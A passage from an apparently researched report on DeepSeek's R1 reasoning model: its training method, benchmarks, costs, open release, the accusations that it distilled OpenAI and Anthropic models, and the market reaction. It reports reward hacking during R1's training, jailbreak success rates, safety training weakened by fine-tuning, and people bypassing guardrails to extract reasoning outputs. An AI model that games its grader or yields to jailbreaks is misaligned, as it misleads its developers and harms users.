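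GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model. For each answer, the quantity that training tries to increase is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the probability of the answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as probable in a single round does not raise the objective any further. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, is the weight given to this drift.

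The more common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a similar clipping rule but needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. For V3, that second model would have had hundreds of billions of parameters. The reward is also hard to predict when the first model may reverse its conclusion a thousand tokens later. In a trial on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit was that it made training cheaper and simpler.

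### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one try per problem, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. In September 2024, OpenAI had reported 74.4% with one try per problem for an unfinished version of o1.

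Part of the gain came late in training, at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped. Guo and colleagues also counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the model used them five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common after step 8,000. In one answer the model stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again.

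The paper calls this "self-evolution", which makes it sound more mysterious than it probably was. V3-Base's training data included a great deal of worked mathematics from the web, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Answers with some checking were presumably right more often, so training made checking more frequent. DeepSeek toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like after comments from *Nature*'s reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

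DeepSeek also tried step-by-step rewards and search, the two methods outsiders had guessed were behind o1, and gave up on both. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step, let alone judge whether one was correct, and using a model to grade steps invited reward hacking. Search was difficult because there are far more ways to continue a text than there are moves in a board game. It also needed a model that could predict which partial solutions were promising, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough one.

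Guo and colleagues cautioned that these failures do not prove the approaches unworkable, and OpenAI may have succeeded with one of them. But competitors no longer had to find out, because DeepSeek had found another method that worked, and it was simpler than either of the popular guesses. OpenAI's secrecy about its own method had protected o1 only until then.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero would have made a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and it followed only 46.6% of the instructions in IFEval, a test of explicit requests such as length limits, compared with 86.1% for V3. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

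The cold start gave the model a readable style to begin from. DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions several times each and kept the correct, legible answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational tone, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples. Guo and colleagues say the purpose was to please users, who like reasoning in the first person, but warn that the lively tone reflects DeepSeek's design choices and may lead people to trust the model too much.

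DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, adding a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. This kept the model from mixing languages but slightly reduced its coding ability.

In the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model answer a much larger set of questions and discarded answers that were wrong, hard to read or in mixed languages. About 600,000 examples of reasoning remained. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other ordinary tasks, many of them from V3's training. It then started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole collection.

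The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, which also rewarded helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek did use models as graders in this round, but only for the final 400 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which the grader's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 (one try) | Codeforces (Elo) | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
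|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After the cold start | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After the filtered fine-tuning | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The cold start made R1's answers more pleasant but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which later stages recovered. On some tests, R1 still scored lower than its rougher predecessor, R1-Zero. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.8% for R1-Zero, and 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1%.

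DeepSeek's claim to have taught reasoning by reward alone therefore applies to R1-Zero. People edited some of the text that shaped R1.

### What the extra training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80. Creating the fine-tuning examples took another 5,000 GPU hours.

| Item | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
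| Creating fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This is about 5% of the GPU hours that V3 took. Adding V3's $5.576 million gives roughly $5.9 million for the runs that produced R1. Like the V3 figure, the $294,000 is incomplete. It leaves out salaries, failed attempts at search and step-by-step rewards, and earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips.

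Even allowing generously for those omissions, adding reasoning to a model as good as V3 was cheap. Any company that had such a model, or had downloaded V3, could in principle have paid for the same training. The expensive parts were building the base model and working out how to train it to reason, and by the end of January DeepSeek had published both the model and the method.

### R1 against o1, test by test

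DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The o1 figures below are for the version that OpenAI offered to developers from 17 December 2024. They come from OpenAI's own reports because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1's API from mainland China, as Guo and colleagues explain.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, one try) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
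| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (Elo) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
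| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 tied in mathematics and programming contests, which had generated most of the excitement about o1. The 0.6-point gap on the AIME is less than one question. The Codeforces ratings are a rougher comparison, because DeepSeek calculated R1's from ten contests using its own test cases. o1 was clearly better at editing code and answering science questions, and far better at recalling facts, so "on par" was a generous description of R1 as a whole, though a fair one of its reasoning.

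A model may score well on a 2024 exam only because the questions were in its training data. DeepSeek deleted any pre-training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but acknowledges that this would miss paraphrased questions. The 2025 AIME is a better check because students took it in February, after R1's release. On average, o1 solved 12.0 of its 15 questions, R1 11.3, V3 3.3 and GPT-4o 2.0. R1 could therefore solve new problems, though perhaps slightly less well than o1.

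Outsiders found much the same. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, R1 shared first place on 24 January with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini. That ranking corrects for style, so longer or better formatted answers gain no advantage. But it came only four days after R1's release, and voters do not always prefer the correct answer. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, tested R1 on scientific tasks such as analysing and plotting data. Sun told Scientific American that it was not the most accurate model but was one of the best at balancing ability with cost.

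### Where R1 fell short

R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It accepted only text, whereas the full o1 could also read images. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 barely improved on V3 in software engineering, because testing a repair to a large program takes so long that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. They also found that R1 sometimes reasoned at length about easy questions and sometimes replied in English to questions in other languages. Showing it a few worked examples, a standard way to help a language model, consistently made it perform worse.

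R1 was also easier to misuse than o1. Guo and colleagues put 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects to several models, first directly and then wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the direct questions and 85.9% of the jailbroken ones. o1 did so for 9.0% and 12.1%, although its figures include the effect of any filters OpenAI ran around the model. DeepSeek's own service also had a filter, which flagged suspicious conversations by keyword and had V3 review them, and this cut R1's figure under jailbreaks to 4.3%. The filter was not part of the weights, so anyone who downloaded R1 got the model without it and could weaken its safety training by fine-tuning.

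### The price

| Price per million tokens | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.55 | $15 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60 |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1 for both input and output. DeepSeek lowered the input price to $0.14 when it could reuse stored work from an earlier request.

Reasoning models write so much that their cost depends mostly on the output price. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. It solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. That many tokens cost about 2 cents at R1's price and 53 cents at o1's. The actual difference would depend on how many tokens o1 needed for the same problems.

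DeepSeek's own figures suggest that it was not setting R1's price this low at a loss to win customers. In February 2025 it published an analysis estimating R1's average daily API income at $562,027 and the profit margin at 545%, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (2026) recounts. Nobody outside the company audited that estimate, and it left out the cost of research. Still, V3's design makes R1 cheap to run, so much of o1's price was probably margin that OpenAI could charge only while it had no close competitor.

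People who did not want to pay could use R1 on DeepSeek's chat website, while OpenAI was still reserving o1 for subscribers.

### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek put the weights of both R1 and R1-Zero on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also allowed people to train other models on the output of its API. Its paper described the reward, algorithm and stages used in training, many of the settings, and the approaches that had failed.

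R1's chain of thought, unlike o1's, was visible on DeepSeek's website and to anyone running the weights, so other developers could train on its long worked solutions.

DeepSeek fine-tuned and released six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, using the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored only 47.0%. For a developer with a small model, copying a stronger model's reasoning was cheaper and worked better than discovering it by trial and error. These results support the commercial reason OpenAI had given for hiding o1's reasoning.

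The small models also made the release useful to ordinary people. DeepSeek's instructions for running the full R1 are written for 16 H800 chips, which few individuals could afford, but a laptop can run the smallest distilled versions.

However, DeepSeek kept the training data and training code private, as Hugging Face noted in *Open-R1*, which announced a project to rebuild them. The only code DeepSeek had published was for running the model. It later gave reviewers of the *Nature* paper its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. In the revised manuscript, it promised to make the same data public but gave the address only as "xxx". V3's pre-training text, the largest part of what R1 learned from, remained secret.

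People could still use R1 and build on it despite these gaps, but outsiders could not check where its abilities came from. This became important when OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models.

### Why Liang Wenfeng publishes

DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 and also published the model's weights, after which neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI could withdraw the capability. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, it would have been a second, cheaper seller of reasoning models, still able to raise its prices or refuse customers.

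Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, had explained the company's policy in a July 2024 interview with Waves, a brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview. Asked how a company could protect itself if it published its inventions, Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's real protection as its staff and the experience they had built up together. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers were pleased to see others take up their ideas, which helped with recruitment.

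Liang also had a national motive. Liang said that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from technology others invented, and that the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality. Liang wanted DeepSeek to contribute to the field and hoped other companies would build products on its models. When the interviewer noted that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both gone from open to closed, Liang ruled out doing the same.

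Liang said that there are no secrets in technology but that replication takes time and money, and he cited Nvidia's chips as an example of a lead that lasts for this reason. On that view, a developer that withholds a capability still gains the time its rivals need to reproduce it, which was 130 days for o1.

It was also easier for DeepSeek to release R1 for free than it would have been for OpenAI. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which had no large subscription business to undercut. DeepSeek gave away an ability that customers could already buy elsewhere, and the release won it worldwide attention. It did lose some income, because companies could run R1 on their own machines without paying.

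DeepSeek still kept to the policy, and by July 2026 it had released every model since R1 under the MIT licence. That month someone leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, which ChinaTalk analysed. Liang told the investors that most of DeepSeek's revenue came from business customers, and gave a hypothetical revenue figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for that year. ChinaTalk reasoned that these customers must have been paying for the API.

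## Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI was saying publicly that DeepSeek might have trained its models on output from OpenAI's models. Better protection of its models could perhaps have kept OpenAI ahead for longer than 130 days if R1 depended on that output, but would have helped very little if DeepSeek could have built R1 without it.

### What distillation can transfer

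To distil a model, called the teacher, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker model, called the student, to make those answers more probable. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains much more information than the finished text. Customers of a closed model mostly get only the text.

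Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic and OpenAI's terms restrict customers' use of their models' output to build competing models.

A student model learns most when it trains on the teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number between 0 and 999, and a student trained on that number alone learns almost nothing about how to find it. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 did well on the exam because they trained on R1's full chains of thought. OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought from its customers.

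They could still use the brief explanations o1 gave with its answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where a team had set out to replicate o1 the day it launched, described doing so in a November 2024 paper. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They also warned that a developer who relies too much on distillation ends up waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

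A rival can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which requires no chain of thought from the teacher. Or the rival can show the teacher a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning behind it. The teacher then produces a plausible account, which may differ from the reasoning it actually used and probably leaves out the wrong turns and corrections that the Shanghai replication team had found useful for training.

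Distillation has limits even when the original model's reasoning is visible. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored below R1 on the AIME, and the smallest distilled model scored far below it. The model being trained has to be good already, and distilled answers replace only a small part of the work of making a good model. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, while the largest amounts Chinese companies have been accused of distilling are in the billions of tokens.

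### The accusation of January 2025

In the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) attributes this account to unnamed sources. Microsoft told OpenAI, which then blocked those users' access, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

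David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said more cautiously that it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek might have done so, and promised to share information as it learned more. It also told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). O'Brien and Chan (2025), in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, noted that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed any specific evidence.

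The timing is consistent with copying, because the downloads happened while DeepSeek was finishing V3 and working on R1. But a large download shows only that somebody collected data. DeepSeek might have trained on the data, used it to compare its own models with OpenAI's, or had nothing to do with the downloads. DeepSeek said it had trouble reaching o1's API from mainland China, which seems at odds with large downloads, but the data may have come from other OpenAI models.

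### The House committee's report of April 2025

On 16 April 2025, the US House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). The report judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model.

The new evidence came from American companies. According to CyberScoop, industry leaders told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts for leading US models. An unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees bypassed guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract "reasoning outputs". OpenAI believed this had sped up R1's development, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

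This was a stronger claim than January's, because reasoning was what OpenAI had tried hardest to hide. It is also hard to evaluate. "Reasoning outputs" could mean o1's raw chains of thought or the after-the-fact explanations that users can get from almost any model. The raw chains would have helped DeepSeek much more. The public saw OpenAI's conclusion but not the account records behind it, and the witnesses were DeepSeek's competitors.

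NSDPI, an institute at the University of Virginia, reached a similar conclusion that month without inside information. Its *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) argues that DeepSeek probably used distillation, because training a good assistant without it requires expensive work by human annotators and methods for avoiding that expense were widely available. This argument applies more to a chatbot's general polish than to its reasoning. The institute also proposed a test in which researchers would distil different teacher models into fresh models, see which linguistic habits carry over, and look for the same habits in the suspect model. Because V3 and R1 are open-weight models, outsiders can look for these habits without DeepSeek's cooperation.

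### DeepSeek's reply and the referees

DeepSeek did not answer reporters' questions in January, but it responded in September 2025 in the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*. In an appendix, its researchers wrote that they had pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that models write for use in training). However, they had noticed that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base might have learned from those models indirectly. They said they had not intentionally added OpenAI's output during the "cooldown", the final phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

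The admission is limited evidence of deliberate copying, because people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years, and any company that crawled the web in 2024 would have collected some.

Scientific American reported that, in exchanges with the journal's referees, DeepSeek's researchers also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, the Ohio State researcher who had tested R1 on scientific tasks, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

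DeepSeek's denials cover the web text and the reasoning examples, but they do not plainly cover the ordinary conversations, essays and instructions it used to fine-tune V3, some of which it reused for R1. The Virginia institute's argument is strongest here, because a helpful manner is one of the easier things to copy from another model. DeepSeek did describe using V3 in place of some human work. To train the model that graded R1's helpfulness, it had V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, and kept 66,000 pairs on which V3 had a clear preference. But this leaves open how V3 learned what a good answer looks like.

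### What DeepSeek could do without OpenAI

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy o1's reasoning. This experimental model reached o1's level on the AIME without any examples of reasoning to copy. V3-Base could hardly have learned the skill from o1's outputs on the web, because o1-preview came out only in September 2024 and OpenAI published just a handful of its chains of thought. DeepSeek published the recipe, and the replications Tunstall mentioned provide evidence that does not depend on DeepSeek's own account of the experiment.

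The dates also suggest independent work. DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, in early 2024, months before OpenAI launched o1. The R1 paper credits Junxiao Song, a core contributor, with proposing the algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November, a little over two months after o1-preview. That would have been a tight schedule for collecting o1's answers, training on them and releasing a product, though the Shanghai researchers did collect answers and train on them in the same period. DeepSeek had much less left to do because it already had the algorithm and a strong base model.

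DeepSeek may still have used some OpenAI output. Microsoft's observations and the testimony to the House committee make it fairly probable that people connected with the company collected it. But nobody has shown publicly that the output went into R1, and R1-Zero is good evidence that R1's reasoning did not depend on it. OpenAI's launch post for o1, which showed that the approach worked, probably helped DeepSeek more than OpenAI's API did.

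### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

The accusations of 2026 were more detailed but mostly concern later models. On 12 February OpenAI published a memo to the House committee alleging that DeepSeek had kept copying over the past year, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that disguised where the requests came from. It added that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically, as The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reported. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported from the same memo that OpenAI's attempts to block the practice had not ended it.

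Anthropic published its own findings on 23 February. It had found that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1%. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The resellers replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

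DeepSeek's share was small but not negligible as training material. It was thirty times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers had selected, and nearly a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had prepared for R1. Anthropic said that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade work against written criteria, and also had it write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Both techniques work even when a model's chain of thought is hidden. DeepSeek also had Claude produce "censorship-safe" versions of answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers at the company, a firmer attribution than Microsoft's in 2024.

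However, Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and did not connect it to V3 or R1. Anthropic also had its own reasons to publish, since it competes with these companies and supports US export controls on chips, and it argued that distillation strengthened the case for those controls. It claimed that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but offered no measurement. A commentary in Just Security concluded from the February disclosures that China's efficiency gains clearly had not rested on engineering alone. This is reasonable for the models of 2025 and later, but the disclosures are weak evidence about R1.

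### The advisory of September 2026

By the spring of 2026 the US government had taken up the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, issued a memo about industrial-scale Chinese distillation on 23 April. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory (2026) on the subject. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

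The agencies stated without qualification that DeepSeek had distilled American models to train V3 and R1. The details they gave do not support this for the versions released in December 2024 and January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models they listed as distilled came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, after the period the agencies gave, which ran from late 2024 to mid-2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of both V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant these.

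Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" were on sale before R1, and o1 is not on the list. The agencies said that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning, but the specific abilities they listed include legal work, writing, answering questions and acting as an agent. Mathematics, which R1 became known for, appears under Moonshot AI and not under DeepSeek. The agencies may have further evidence that they did not publish, but the published evidence seems to describe a company improving its general assistant after R1 came out.

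The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. At o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would have cost only $600,000, about a tenth of DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to do the American research that made the answers worth buying, but the agencies did not estimate that saving. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the agencies presented no accounting of their own.

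They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld noted that this was an inference with no direct evidence. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

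### How much distillation narrows the gap

Chinese officials had already defended distillation in private, at a meeting with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July 2026. The Americans warned Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

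Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. These papers are better evidence than anonymous testimony because the researchers describe what they did. But the researchers used the material to train small models in particular skills, so the papers provide little evidence about why the best Chinese models perform well.

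Opinions differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The AsiaOne version of the report gives no figure from either side.

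DeepSeek's own experiment is more informative, though it measures something narrower. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did far better on the AIME after training on R1's outputs than after reinforcement learning alone. But that model was small, DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, and the much larger V3-Base did better still without a teacher model.

Kratsios doubted that companies could rely on distillation for long, because suppliers are getting better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate their defences through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a commentary from Fudan University. The three US agencies advised suppliers to go further and subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could harm honest customers,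 since heavy legitimate use can look much like distillation and suppliers will sometimes mistake one for the other.

Such defences might delay a rival that needs the output of American models to train its own for agent work, where a program often cannot check whether the result is good. They would have delayed R1 much less, because DeepSeek learned to train a reasoning model using its own base model and problems with known answers.

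## What followed once the weights were public, January to August 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on Monday, 20 January 2025. By the following Monday, its free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and investors were selling shares in the companies that supply AI developers with chips, buildings and electricity.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, fell just under 17% that day. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) put the loss at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street and more than double the previous record. Other companies' shares also fell.

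| Company | Business | Fall on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre equipment | 29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | 28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | 20.8% |
| Broadcom | Chips | 17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 17.0% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | 13.8% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | 4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | 2.1% |

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at an American wealth manager, told Reuters that if DeepSeek's model was better and cheaper, the world might need fewer chips, power stations and large data centres. Shares in companies selling those things fell much further than shares in Microsoft and Alphabet, which mostly buy them and could gain from cheaper AI.

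This inference depended partly on treating DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million as comparable with American companies' spending, although it covered only V3's final training run. The figure was also a month old by then, so investors were probably reacting more to the app's sudden popularity than to new information about cost.

The other assumption was that cheaper AI would reduce spending on AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at the time that people might instead use so much more of it that total spending would rise. He cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that began on the day of the crash was $215.9 billion, about 65% more than the year before. Demand did not fall as predicted, but this doesn't prove that cheap models raised it, because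 American companies had other reasons to keep buying chips.

Some investors had doubted the sell-off from the start. Daniel Morgan, a fund manager whose firm held almost a million Nvidia shares, called it an over-reaction, partly because he mistakenly thought DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs. The full R1 needs a server with about 16 chips. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, quoted the analyst Dan Ives, who said that DeepSeek could not replicate the infrastructure of the American technology giants and that no major US company would build its AI on DeepSeek's work. Ives was right about the infrastructure, but because the weights were public, the giants could run R1 on theirs, and the first did so two days later.

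### American clouds host R1 while governments ban the app

Microsoft added R1 to Azure AI Foundry, its catalogue of AI models for businesses, on 29 January (Xinhua, *Microsoft brings DeepSeek to its cloud*, 2025). The same day, OpenAI, whose largest investor was Microsoft, told newspapers that DeepSeek might have copied its models. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered R1 from 30 January. In a March post, *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS said that thousands of customers had deployed DeepSeek's models there.

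Neither AWS nor Microsoft needed DeepSeek's agreement, because the MIT licence already allowed anyone to sell access to the model. AWS promised not to share customers' questions or the model's answers with the model's developer, so an American bank could use R1 without sending anything to China. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog* described safety testing and a content filter that was on by default, though customers could turn it off.

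Governments meanwhile acted against DeepSeek's own service. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), ordered the two DeepSeek companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, an answer it found "entirely unsatisfactory". In the first week of February, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted the service on government systems, according to Fortune (2025). By mid-February, when South Korea halted new downloads of the app, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia had banned it from state-owned devices, GZERO Media reported.

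South Korea's halt was the mildest of the measures affecting the public and the easiest to end. DeepSeek had admitted neglecting some of the country's rules on personal data, and the app returned at the end of April, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Regulators were worried mostly about where users' data went. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored it on servers in China, and a Chinese company can hardly refuse a request from its government. But a downloaded copy of R1 sends nothing back to DeepSeek. The Italian order restricted what two companies did with personal data, so it did not affect an Italian firm running R1 on its own computers or renting it from a cloud company. The bans could therefore be quite effective at protecting data while doing almost nothing to limit who had the capability.

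By September 2025, R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model on the site, according to Scientific American. The number of users is smaller, since one organisation may download a model many times. DeepSeek could have deleted its page, but anyone with a copy was free to post it again. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as having "no undo button" and says even a restrictive licence is hard to enforce. It cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although Meta's licence prohibited this. R1's licence contained no such restriction.

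### Three attempts to reproduce reasoning models

People could get R1's ability by downloading it, but other developers wanted to make reasoning models of their own. They could train on R1's outputs, train on another model's outputs, or use only the method DeepSeek had published. Three projects from the first weeks after the release each took a different route.

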